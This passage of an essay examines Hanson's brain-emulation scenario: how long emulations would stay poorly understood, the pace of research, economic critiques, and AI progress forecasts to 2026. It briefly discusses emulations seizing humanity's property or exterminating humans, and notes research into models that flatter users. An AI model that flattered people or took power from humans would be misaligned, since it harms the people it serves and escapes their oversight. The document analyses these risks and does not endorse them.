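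Smigrodzki accepted this reasoning but denied that it mattered much, because the complicated lower parts handle things like signals from the gut, and "are not important for being smart." He was thinking of people who want to build artificial intelligence, but his answer also applies to emulations. Engineers who understood only the cortex could redesign it and leave the brainstem as scanned. They would need to know which signals the brainstem needs and which it sends, but not how it produces them. Hanson's distinction therefore supports his scenario only if the most complicated parts are closely involved in the abilities people want to improve. That seems more likely for motivation and attention than for arithmetic.

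### How much old software can tell us

Programmers disagree about Hanson's claim that software decays as people adapt it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whom Hanson quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, offered Linux as a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote it for one type of personal computer, and after many revisions it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson replied that systems like this last because their core architecture suits a stable problem and hasn't had to change. This may be true, but it makes his hypothesis hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which parts of a program are its core. Hanson still held that large codebases inevitably decay when he spoke to Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

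His view of the brain has become more complicated. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson says brains seem less modular than the software people write, with dense connections everywhere. But he sees little sign of decay in the old, evolved systems that people use to learn. He explains this by arguing that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution couldn't keep adding new parts and had to organise existing ones better. If so, brains are densely connected but well organised, and calling them "spaghetti" is misleading.

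Software decay is also weaker evidence about understanding than it may seem, because companies often try to replace old programs that nobody understands. Willison (2026) warns that such projects can drag on until priorities change, leaving the company with two systems instead of one. He recommends writing automated tests for the old system and then reorganising selected parts. Owners of emulations could try either approach, and replacing the emulations could end Hanson's era even if nobody ever fully understood them.

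### What full access adds

Smigrodzki's best argument is about the speed of experiments. He said that researchers who alter a mouse's genes wait between six months and a couple of years to see the effects and plan the next round, whereas a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. Even the six-month wait is more than 50,000 times as long as the programmer's. Once neuroscientists can put brain circuits into computers, they can learn at closer to the programmer's pace.

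Researchers would also learn more from each experiment on an emulation, because they could repeat an event exactly. Suppose that silencing some cells slows a person's answers by 1 millisecond, but a living person's response times vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Researchers would need about 800 trials with the cells active and 800 with them silenced for the difference to be twice its standard error. With an emulation, they could run two trials from the same saved state, silencing the cells in only one, and any difference would be due to the silencing. They would still have to repeat the comparison from other starting states to find out whether the effect was general.

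Lesions would be reversible too. Researchers could silence a group of cells for a tenth of a second, see what changed before the other cells compensated, then restore the original. They could do the same with pairs of groups, which would reveal parts that back each other up.

Researchers could study any cell in an emulation without storing a recording of every cell, which would take 85 terabytes per subjective second at one byte per neuron every millisecond. If they kept the starting state and the inputs, they could replay the episode later and record whatever they had missed.

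Researchers trying to explain an emulation would also have fewer places to look than with a living brain. Byrnes describes a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s. It worked partly through electrical side effects that its wiring diagram didn't show, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Living neurons may exploit similar side effects, but everything that influences an emulated neuron is somewhere in the program.

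Full access to an emulation wouldn't tell researchers what to look for. Jonas and Kording had full access to a microchip, but the neuroscience methods they tried on it didn't explain how it worked. In the 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg suggested a test that could help researchers choose better methods. They would convert an artificial network whose function is known into realistic model neurons, simulate a scan of the result, and try to recover the function from the scan. Since they would already know the function, they could check their answer. Success would show that a method works on that kind of network, but a brain might rely on mechanisms that nobody had thought to include.

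### Networks that people can already read

Developers of artificial neural networks have this kind of access today. They can save a network, rerun it, switch off any unit and read every number in it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have explained a few tiny networks almost completely. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its language models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but reported that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By 2026 researchers could find, and sometimes adjust, particular tendencies in large models, such as flattering the user, but nobody could explain a large model as a whole.

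Engineers wrote the learning rules for these networks, so they know the "small number of principles" exactly, but they still can't read most of what the networks have learned. This partly supports Hanson, because Smigrodzki could be right about the brain's principles and still underestimate how long people would take to learn to edit a particular mind.

But the same engineers regularly improve their networks by changing the architecture or the training method, training a new network, and keeping the design if it does better. If owners of emulations understood the brain's rules for growth and learning, they could likewise alter those rules, raise a new mind from infancy, and see how it turned out. At 1,000 times human speed, 20 subjective years of upbringing would take about a week. The accountant's brain would be no better understood, but she might soon have competitors with redesigned brains.

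### Partial understanding and brain-inspired AI

Byrnes argues that people can often rebuild what a brain circuit does long before they can explain how its cells do it. His example is the lobster's stomach circuit, which produces a rhythm that a programmer could write in a single line of code. After decades of work, neuroscientists still can't fully explain how its neurons produce that rhythm. He thinks the same is true of whatever makes the human cortex useful. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might have evolved because it helped in hundreds of unrelated situations.

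In machine vision, engineers have already used discoveries about the brain without a complete explanation of the visual cortex. Stanford HAI traces several ingredients of the networks that came to dominate the field to discoveries about the visual system, including its layers of processing and its map-like arrangement of cells. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that scientists working towards emulation might similarly learn just enough about the brain to build artificial intelligence inspired by it before they achieve emulation.

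Byrnes goes further and expects people to understand the brain before they can emulate it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he describes the neurons that release pulses of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes during breastfeeding. Researchers knew what these cells did, but took about twenty more years to explain how. This was partly because the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs. Engineers who built an emulation from standard neuron models would have left this out.

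Understanding also helps engineers simplify an emulation. Byrnes says that if they know how a circuit depends on changes in gene activity, they can judge what they would lose by leaving those changes out, and may find an easier substitute. Without that knowledge, they can only remove something and test whether the emulation still behaves normally, and the test could miss a fault that develops slowly.

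Byrnes would prefer opaque emulations, because nobody could do much with them except run them. Once people understood how they worked, someone might give an emulation ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its natural drives with a desire to raise a share price. He expects any period with emulations but no separately built brain-like AI to last "at most a couple years". Hanson gives the early emulation era about the same length, but he expects people not to understand the brain's algorithms during that time, whereas Byrnes expects them to understand the algorithms throughout.

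Hanson allows that researchers close to emulating a brain would have better data and simulations for understanding its parts, but he thinks there are too many parts for them to finish before emulation arrives. Even if he is right, they would continue the work afterwards, and some of the researchers would be emulations themselves.

### How quickly emulated researchers could finish

Hanson suggests that the era would last a year or two and that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, an emulation could do about 1,000 years of thinking in one year, which makes it harder to explain why emulations would stay poorly understood for that long.

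Suppose, purely for illustration, that deep understanding requires 5 million researcher-years. A hundred thousand human scientists would take 50 years. Ten thousand emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would do 10 million researcher-years of work per calendar year and finish in six months. If the task were ten times larger, they would need five years, and Hanson's era would end long before they finished.

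A fixed number of researchers is an odd assumption, though, when Hanson expects the economy to double about every month. If the number of researchers doubled every month too, the work they had completed after *t* months would be about

1.2 million × (2ᵗ − 1) researcher-years.

| Work required (researcher-years) | Time with 10,000 researchers throughout | Time if their number doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
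| 5 million | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 50 million | 5 years | 5.4 months |
| 500 million | 50 years | 8.7 months |
| 5 billion | 500 years | 12 months |

With steady growth, making the brain ten times harder to understand adds only about three months to the task. For the amount of work alone to keep the brain poorly understood for two years, the task would have to be extraordinarily hard.

Hanson's growth rate may be wrong. A post on Econlib (2016) calls monthly doubling an extraordinary claim for which he lacks the necessary evidence. If the number of researchers doubled only once a year, they would take about 2.2 years to complete 50 million researcher-years of work and 8.4 years to complete 5 billion. But the early emulation era would probably also last longer in a slower economy, so slower growth doesn't clearly help Hanson's case.

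The economist Bryan Caplan used similar reasoning against Hanson about the risk that emulations would seize humanity's property. He pointed out on Econlib (2016) that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance over a calendar year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. A scientific breakthrough with the same chance per generation would be just as likely within the year.

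### Steps that have to wait for one another

Adding researchers doesn't speed up discoveries that must happen in order. If understanding the brain requires a sequence of such discoveries that takes 3,000 subjective years, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need at least three years, however many there are. That would be a very long sequence, since modern neuroscience is less than 150 years old.

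Experiments could create a more realistic delay. Ten successive six-month mouse experiments would take five years, however fast the scientists worked. But researchers who want to redesign emulations need to understand emulations rather than biological brains, and they could do most of those experiments in software. Testing new minds would take longer. If researchers had to raise each one for 20 subjective years before designing the next, 50 rounds would take a calendar year at a thousand times human speed.

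They could shorten this by running the new minds faster. At 10,000 times human speed, the 50 rounds would take about five weeks. The company paying for them would need ten times as much hardware, but for a tenth of the time.

### Whether slow growth rescues the scenario

Hanson denies that running faster than humans would by itself do much for economic growth. This seems to follow from his view that an emulation's cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed. One that runs at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as 1,000 at human speed, and do about as much work. The 10,000 researchers in the illustration would therefore be equivalent to about 10 million at human speed, in both cost and output.

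The difficulty remains even after this correction, because the research depends on the total amount of thinking the economy can supply, and Hanson's economy could supply an enormous amount. In a population of a billion emulations running at the typical speed, the 10,000 researchers would be one worker in 100,000. Running emulations faster also shortens the time needed for steps that must happen in order, even when it doesn't increase the total amount of work done.

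Hanson could defend his position better by measuring progress in economic doublings. The industrial economy has doubled roughly every 15 years, so 12 monthly doublings of the emulation economy would correspond to about 180 years of industrial growth. In the last 180 years scientists discovered the neuron and much else, but they still don't understand the brain deeply. If understanding advances by a similar amount with each doubling, brains could still be poorly understood at the end of the era. Hanson adds that growth in the emulation economy would depend more on making more workers and machines, and less on innovation, than growth does today.

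The argument is weakest in assuming that neuroscience would advance no faster per doubling than it has so far. For most of those 180 years, scientists had no way to record more than a few neurons at once, let alone replay a thought with some of its neurons switched off. Hanson also says that innovation would matter greatly to emulations, and few innovations would be worth more than a better mind. His era could still last a year or two if understanding the brain took billions of researcher-years, if it required a very long chain of slow steps, or if hardly anyone funded the work. He gives some reason to believe the first, but his views on growth don't establish any of the three.

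Even a short era would seem long to the emulations living in it. With monthly doubling, researchers would need 5.4 months to finish the 50-million-year task, and a typical emulation would experience about 450 years in that time.

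## Why analyse the period before emulations are understood

Hanson wrote a book about this short era but said very little about what comes after it, when someone might understand brains well enough to redesign them. Separating how mature emulations are from how deeply anyone understands them helps in judging that choice.

| | Shallow understanding | Deep understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Immature emulations | Today. Researchers run crude models of a fly's brain, and nobody can emulate or redesign a human one. | Engineers know how brains produce thought, but can't yet copy a particular person cheaply and reliably. |
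| Mature emulations | The early emulation era. Anyone with enough hardware can run copies of a person, but nobody can do much to change them. | Engineers can copy minds, merge them and design new ones. |

The early emulation era would happen only if emulations matured before neuroscientists understood the brain. If that understanding came first, as Steven Byrnes expects, engineers would already know how to redesign the first cheap emulations. Emulation and neuroscience could also advance together, and the era might then be too brief or too indistinct to notice.

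Both maturity and understanding come in degrees. An emulation might be reliable for an hour's work but unable to form lasting memories, and engineers might understand the cortex but not the brainstem. An economist can usefully date the end of the era to when redesigned minds outcompete copied ones in most jobs. Until then, discoveries about the brain would have little effect on wages or careers.

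### Reasons for starting with the opaque era

One reason to start with poorly understood emulations is that they would come before well-understood ones. That order holds only if emulations do mature first, and it's a good reason only if the later era depends on how the earlier one went. Some readers wanted Hanson to look further ahead. A review on Bayesian Investor calls his book too conservative to tackle later eras in which stranger minds dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, called the scenario very incomplete because he expected the emulations to build an artificial intelligence far superior to humans within about two years.

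A better reason is that the era's minds would be human, so existing research on people would apply to them. Hanson told Andy Fitch, in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that when he doesn't know why people do something, he assumes they will keep doing it. For example, there are several theories about why people swear, but he can predict that emulations will swear too without choosing between them. If engineers could redesign brains, he would need to know what swearing is for to predict whether the redesigned minds would still do it.

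Hanson bases three predictions about emulations on one human trait, mental fatigue. In a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restore it. He infers that emulations will spend roughly a tenth of the workday on breaks, that employers will design many tasks to take about an hour, and that many short-lived copies will last about that long. An engineer who could remove fatigue would undermine all three predictions.

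But human minds in unfamiliar situations may not behave as research on people suggests. Hanson told Fitch that he had struggled to work out how emulations would feel about their copies, because no relationship people have now is much like that one. His predictions about fatigue are therefore better supported than his predictions about life among a thousand copies of oneself.

Hanson also wants a simple baseline. In the book's *Introduction*, he says he is looking for the scenario from which it is easiest to project variations, and that the real future will probably be stranger. Physics students similarly start by learning how objects fall without air resistance, which is nearly right for a cannonball but badly wrong for a feather. The usefulness of Hanson's baseline depends on how many of his conclusions still hold when an assumption changes.

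Finally, the era might affect what follows. Emulations would probably do the research that ended the era, and the first redesigned minds would presumably be altered versions of the people whom employers had already copied. Kokotajlo thought the outcome would depend on who built the successors to emulations and how much effort they put into safety. He noted that fast emulations could work more carefully, but that fierce competition would discourage this.

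Hanson's account of history gives mixed support to this idea. He says that people who kept to the old ways in earlier transitions soon lost influence, but he also thinks old values can last a very long time. In his view, farming societies used religion and social pressure to suppress the attitudes of their forager ancestors, which returned when industry made people rich. But foragers, farmers and factory workers all had much the same brains, so this history offers little guidance about which values would last once engineers could alter the brain.

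### Looking where the light is good

Only the reason about order bears on how likely the era is. Human minds and a simple baseline make the era easier to study, and its influence on later events would make it more important if it happened.

Hanson told Fitch that he was looking for his keys under the lamppost, as theorists usually do, meaning that he studies what is easy to study. He analyses the settled era rather than the transition to it because a settled society should be easier to understand. His simplifying assumptions also include two of the scenario's main features, lightly regulated competition and emulations that are hard to modify. The second is a forecast about neuroscience, and it isn't more likely to be true because it makes a social scientist's work easier.

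Searching for lost keys under a lamppost can be sensible even if they are probably elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where a search would find them 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that they are in the dark, where a search would find them 5% of the time. Searching under the lamp would succeed 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8) and searching in the dark 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05), so the lamp is the better place to start.

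Unlike someone looking for keys under a lamp, who soon learns whether they are there, someone analysing an imaginary society will reach conclusions whether or not that society ever exists. Vivid conclusions can also make the society seem more likely than it is. Hanson told Fitch that readers of fiction make this mistake, and that to avoid encouraging it he almost never builds one conclusion on several uncertain details. This is sensible, because four independent details that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all being true. But it doesn't help if the assumption of opacity is wrong, because much of the book rests on that one assumption.

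### Which conclusions depend on opacity

The table sorts Hanson's main conclusions by whether they depend on engineers lacking a deep understanding of brains. A conclusion marked "No" doesn't depend on this, but it could still be wrong for other reasons.

| Hanson's conclusion | Does it depend on opacity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | No | Owners gain by making more copies until wages reach that cost |
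| Emulations run at widely varied speeds | No | An owner can rent more or fewer processors |
| The economy doubles about every month | No | Owners can add workers as fast as factories make hardware |
| Emulations live in a few dense cities | No | Fast minds notice delays when they communicate over long distances |
| Emulations fear the theft of their minds | No | A thief with a copy of the file can run it |
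| Most emulations are copies of about a thousand people | Partly | Copying makes this possible, and opacity prevents engineers from designing better workers |
| Copies that last a few hours do many of the tasks | Partly | Copying makes them cheap, but a redesigned mind might not need a whole person for each task |
| Whole minds are the unit of labour | Yes | Nobody can separate a skill from the rest of the mind |
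| Personalities stay close to the human range | Yes | Engineers can't build other kinds of mind that work |
| Emulations need breaks and leisure | Yes | Nobody knows how to remove these needs without doing harm |
| Poverty makes emulations more conservative | Yes | Hanson extrapolates from poor human societies |
| Old minds retire | Yes | Nobody can make a rigid mind flexible again |

Most of the economic conclusions depend only on copying being cheap. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $10,000 a year and accountants earn $60,000. The owner of an emulated accountant makes $50,000 a year from each extra copy, and rival owners will keep adding copies until the pay is not much more than $10,000. This requires only one good accountant who is willing to be copied, and nobody has to understand how her brain does the work. A monopoly or a law limiting copying could prevent this fall in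 pay.

The conclusion about growth doesn't depend on opacity either, but it is much more doubtful. Caplan wrote on Econlib that even if emulations arrived, a one-in-a-million chance of them making the world economy double every month would be a generous estimate. He expected growth to run into one bottleneck after another, including planning laws and shortages of natural resources. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry, and that growth sped up enormously both times.

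If engineers could redesign minds early, the low wages would make redesign more attractive. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined researchers making an emulation that does the same work with 10% less processing power. If an ordinary emulation costs 100 to run and earns about 100, the improved one costs 90. The researchers could charge a licence fee of 5, and employers would still save 5 on every worker. Ordinary emulations already earn barely enough to cover their hardware, so they couldn't compete by accepting lower pay, and the slightly improved one could take over a whole industry.

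Programmers might get the 10% by writing faster code for the cell models, which wouldn't change how the accountant thinks. But if the saving came from changing how she thought, people like her would soon have no work, because wages would settle at the hardware cost of the redesigned minds and an owner who ran an unmodified person would lose money. So the rule that wages fall to the cost of hardware might still hold after the human workers Hanson had in mind had been replaced.

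In Overcoming Bias' *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson says that once human minds run on the same hardware as other software, such competition would depend on which kind is more productive at which task. But he doesn't expect engineers to throw the human design away. He told Alexander that the parts of the mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again. If he's right, the first redesigned workers would still be recognisably human, and his baseline would gradually become less accurate.

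### Caplan on docile workers

Employers who couldn't redesign minds could still choose which ones to copy. Caplan argued on Econlib that Hanson hadn't worked out what this implies. Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how people typically behave, yet he expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. If they did, he said, most of the details Hanson predicts would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

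Caplan also expected owners to treat emulations as slaves. In a July 2016 Econlib post, he predicted that people would see emulations as machines and so treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. He thought threats would work. Most motivation research covers workers who can quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Caplan added that slave owners have often lacked good information about what each slave could do, so harsh quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment. The owner of a thousand copies of one accountant, though, would know very well what she could do.

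Hanson answered that people can differ a great deal in how hard they work and how readily they submit without becoming robots. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He thought threats of pain were useful mainly for routine physical work. Nobody uses torture to motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, and he preferred to compare emulations to them.

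Hanson also pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This would give early volunteers some bargaining power, but it wouldn't protect a copy that someone stole later. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) took no position on emulations but criticised Hanson's use of history, calling some statements in his review of the slavery literature simply wrong.

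Opacity does limit Caplan's argument in one way. If docility and skill at accounting are unrelated, an employer who wants someone in the top thousandth for both has about 8,000 people to choose from among eight billion, but should expect to find nobody in the top millionth for both. Employers who can only select must therefore give up some docility to get more skill, whereas engineers who could redesign minds might supply both.

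Tom West, one of Caplan's readers, suggested a more drastic solution: keeping the intellect but removing self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part of the brain that engineers could remove while leaving the rest working. West agreed, but he couldn't imagine people learning to emulate a brain without also learning how to make such changes, which in effect denies that there would ever be an early era of poorly understood emulations.

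Caplan said that if emulations were docile slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson didn't think docility mattered that much and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan published the results in *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It) and lowered his figure to 80%. For example, Hanson had written that emulations would find comfort in knowing that upsetting life events were part of a plan, and Caplan objected that only doing a bad job would upset them.

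In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson redid the tally of Caplan's disagreements with the book. He set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had quoted, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or was disputing a word. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements arose because Caplan took emulations to be robot-like, and without those six the share would be about 31%. The sample is small, and the tally measures how far two economists agree, not how accurate the book is. Still, it suggests that docility matters more to the book than Hanson had thought and less than Caplan had claimed.

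### Alexander on tweaked workers

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the *Slate Star Codex* review, thought that even the limited tweaks Hanson allows would soon make emulations inhuman. Hanson suggests that some emulations might suppress their sexual desire to save time. Alexander noted that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and expected employers to adopt the equivalent almost immediately. Employers could also apply the effect of a stimulant to only the useful parts of an emulated brain. The emulation would have no body to harm, and they could restore a backup if anything went wrong.

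Alexander was more worried that if an employer could switch an emulation's feelings of reward on and off directly, the emulation might never want to think about anything except its current task. He considered this worse than slavery. He saw little difference between a world of such workers and an economy in which companies run by algorithms trade only with one another and no people benefit.

Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make workers more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships, which love and sex can help with. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the sort of person employers in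 an emulation economy would want to copy more or less unchanged.

Hanson's reply is a fairly good answer about stimulants, which have so far given healthy adults only small gains, although a more precisely targeted effect might be larger. But it didn't deal with direct control of reward. Engineers wouldn't need to know how a brain reasons to build a switch that controls reward. They would only need to find the signals that carry reward and observe what happened when they changed them. Hanson told Fitch that he assumes tweaks will be limited in both range and consequences, but the difficulty of understanding brains doesn't guarantee that the consequences will be limited.

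An employer would still have to decide what to reward. An accountant who felt intense pleasure whenever she closed a file might close files without checking them. Controlling reward would therefore work best where output is easy to measure, and human personalities would be more likely to persist in jobs that call for judgement.

Alexander also suspected that Hanson kept his emulations human because readers enjoy stories about people, much as science fiction films keep human pilots in their spaceships. That preference may explain part of the book's appeal, but it doesn't affect whether brains are hard to understand.

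### Baum on whether to make emulations at all

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, was more concerned with whether anyone should create emulations than with what they would be like. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he argued that Hanson was too optimistic about biological humans, many of whom Hanson expects to live comfortably on their investments. Baum thought that much cleverer emulations would find a way to take that income, and that humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them.

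Hanson had already responded to a similar objection from Caplan by arguing that emulations who retire to slow speeds would depend on the same property laws as humans, so other emulations might hesitate to break those laws. He called this a reasonable hope and said he could offer few guarantees. After they debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

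Baum also worried that emulations might not be conscious, in which case replacing people with them would destroy what makes life worth living. Hanson leaves this question aside, and his economic predictions don't depend on it, because an employer pays for what a worker does. But it matters a great deal in judging whether the era would be good. Baum's other worry was that a few bombs could kill most emulations if they lived in a handful of cities. They would crowd together to avoid communication delays, so understanding their minds better wouldn't remove the danger.

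Baum saw a case for holding back some neuroscience and brain imaging research until people know whether emulation is a good idea, though he thought its near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks. He agreed with Hanson that the subject deserves serious attention now, but the decisions he had in mind would come before or during the transition, which Hanson mostly sets aside.

### What odds would justify the effort

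Fitch said that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Those odds don't discredit the forecast, because almost any detailed forecast is unlikely to be completely accurate. If a book makes a hundred independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 38,000, but a reader should still expect 90 of them to be true.

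In another passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, Hanson says he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. Taken at face value, these figures imply that he gives the assumptions about a one-in-three chance of holding (10 ÷ 30), if the analysis is useless when they fail. If it is still somewhat useful then, the implied chance is lower.

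Alexander thought Hanson was too confident about what forecasters can do. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins as someone who did a good job in 1900 of predicting life a century later. Alexander went through Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. Alexander saw a similar fault in Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will lead people to adopt the most efficient institutions.

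Hanson sets a much lower bar for whether a scenario is worth studying. He told Horgan that if the future is important enough for a hundred books about different scenarios, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. In keeping with this rule, he later proposed to Open Philanthropy that he spend three years on a similar analysis of a future in which artificial intelligence doesn't come from brain emulations.

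Even Caplan, who called the age of emulations astronomically unlikely in one post, wrote in the next that he could believe in a 1% chance of emulations within a century. If emulations had a 50% chance of maturing before anyone understood them, the early emulation era would have a 0.5% chance, enough to justify one book in two hundred. Hanson's figures would justify many more. But allotting books by probability treats all scenarios as equally important and equally easy to study. It also gives no reason to study an unlikely scenario first, since one with a 20% chance would deserve twenty books in a hundred.

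## Whether the scenario survives if artificial intelligence comes first

Even if emulations matured before anyone understood brains, there might be little work for them. Employers would have no reason to copy an accountant if other artificial intelligence (AI) already did accounts more cheaply. Hanson expects other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, so employers would want emulated workers for a substantial period. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls slow progress in other AI one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book.

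### How Hanson reached the estimate

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012, just after presenting a paper at an AI conference, he estimated how far the field had come in about twenty years. His guess in *AI Progress Estimate* was 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He kept asking experienced researchers the same question until 2017 and added their answers to his post.

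If a field covers a fraction *p* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, it needs 20/*p* years in total, of which 20/*p* − 20 remain. Progress of 10% implies a total of 200 years, and 5% implies 400. This is the basis for the "two to four centuries" that Hanson quoted in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He thinks emulations could be about a century away. AI would cover another 25–50% of the distance in that time, which roughly matches his assumption.

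The individual answers varied enormously.

| Researcher and field | Progress in 20 years | Years remaining at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
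| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

### Weak points in the extrapolation

About 15 people answered Hanson's question, largely people he ran into at talks and workshops. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates from their median answer that human-level AI would arrive 372 years after 2020. One answer of 5%, given in 2012, produces exactly that number (400 years, minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020). With so few answers and such a wide range, the median depends heavily on which fields Hanson happened to ask about.

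A larger survey by AI Impacts in 2016 gave a very different result. It asked machine learning researchers how far their fields had come since they joined, and the 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Only eight of the 2016 respondents had that much experience, and their median was 142 years, compared with 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. Newcomers may overrate recent work, but if most of the progress was recent, the veterans' estimates averaged slow years with fast ones, and the newcomers' estimates were a better guide to the current pace.

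These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If a field covered 5% of the distance in its first 20 years, and its progress then doubled every 20 years, it would finish in less than 70 more years instead of 380. AI Impacts could count the views of nine people in Hanson's survey on whether the pace was changing. Four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down. In the 2016 survey, 67% said it was speeding up.

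There is also no unit for measuring the distance to human ability. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noticed that experts expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, even though the rate of progress they reported implied it would take centuries. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have included unusually slow fields, or researchers who were hard to impress. Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had used his own informal survey instead of more rigorous ones.

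Hanson also had a theoretical reason to expect slow progress. He told io9 that the mind relies on a vast inherited store of tricks, so nobody should expect a few general algorithms to make machines good at everything. He may be right about the tricks, but engineers didn't have to discover them one at a time to build language models. They applied a general learning rule to an enormous amount of human writing, and the trained models could do many things that nobody had programmed. Machine learning resembles emulation in this respect, since both reproduce human abilities without anyone explaining how those abilities work. Hanson saw that brain scans might let engineers avoid having to understand the mind, but he underestimated how far training data could do the same.

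### The record to late 2026

At the pace Hanson's respondents typically reported, AI should have covered only about 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level ability from 2012 to 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 it put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything higher. METR's tasks mainly involve software and are easier to specify and check than most jobs. Still, progress has surprised even people who follow it closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee says that forecasts about software made in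 January 2026 felt much too conservative a month later.

AI systems have also become better at improving other AI systems. A benchmark called PostTrainBench measures how much a system can improve an existing language model. According to Import AI (2026), the best score was 9.9% in September 2025 and 23.2% in March 2026, and a system called Locus reached 44.7% in August 2026. Locus runs on Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus, so part of the gain came from the software around the model.

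In September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether he would have thought in 2006 that the latest news looked like the start of runaway progress in AI, and answered "yes, absolutely" (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. But he still unloads his own dishwasher, so Hanson's respondents in robotics, who reported progress of 5% or less, may have been closer to the truth than those who worked on language.

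Hanson prefers an economic test. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he argued that people earn far more for their work than machines do, and machines far more than AI, so it will be time to worry about AI displacing people when AI's share of earnings is high. This test avoids mistaking an impressive demonstration for a useful worker, but it gives little warning if the share grows quickly. A share of 0.1% that doubled every year would pass half in nine years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes evidence on both sides, citing an explosion in AI revenue but also AI's continuing struggles to run a business.

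Forecasts still differ widely, partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The researchers in the 2016 survey, asked directly about human-level machine intelligence, gave a median of 2056. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI is a "normal technology" unless some discontinuity occurs, and is not very worried about AI repeatedly improving itself. Someone could accept Narayanan's view and still think that Hanson's survey was much too pessimistic.

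### What Hanson has said since the book

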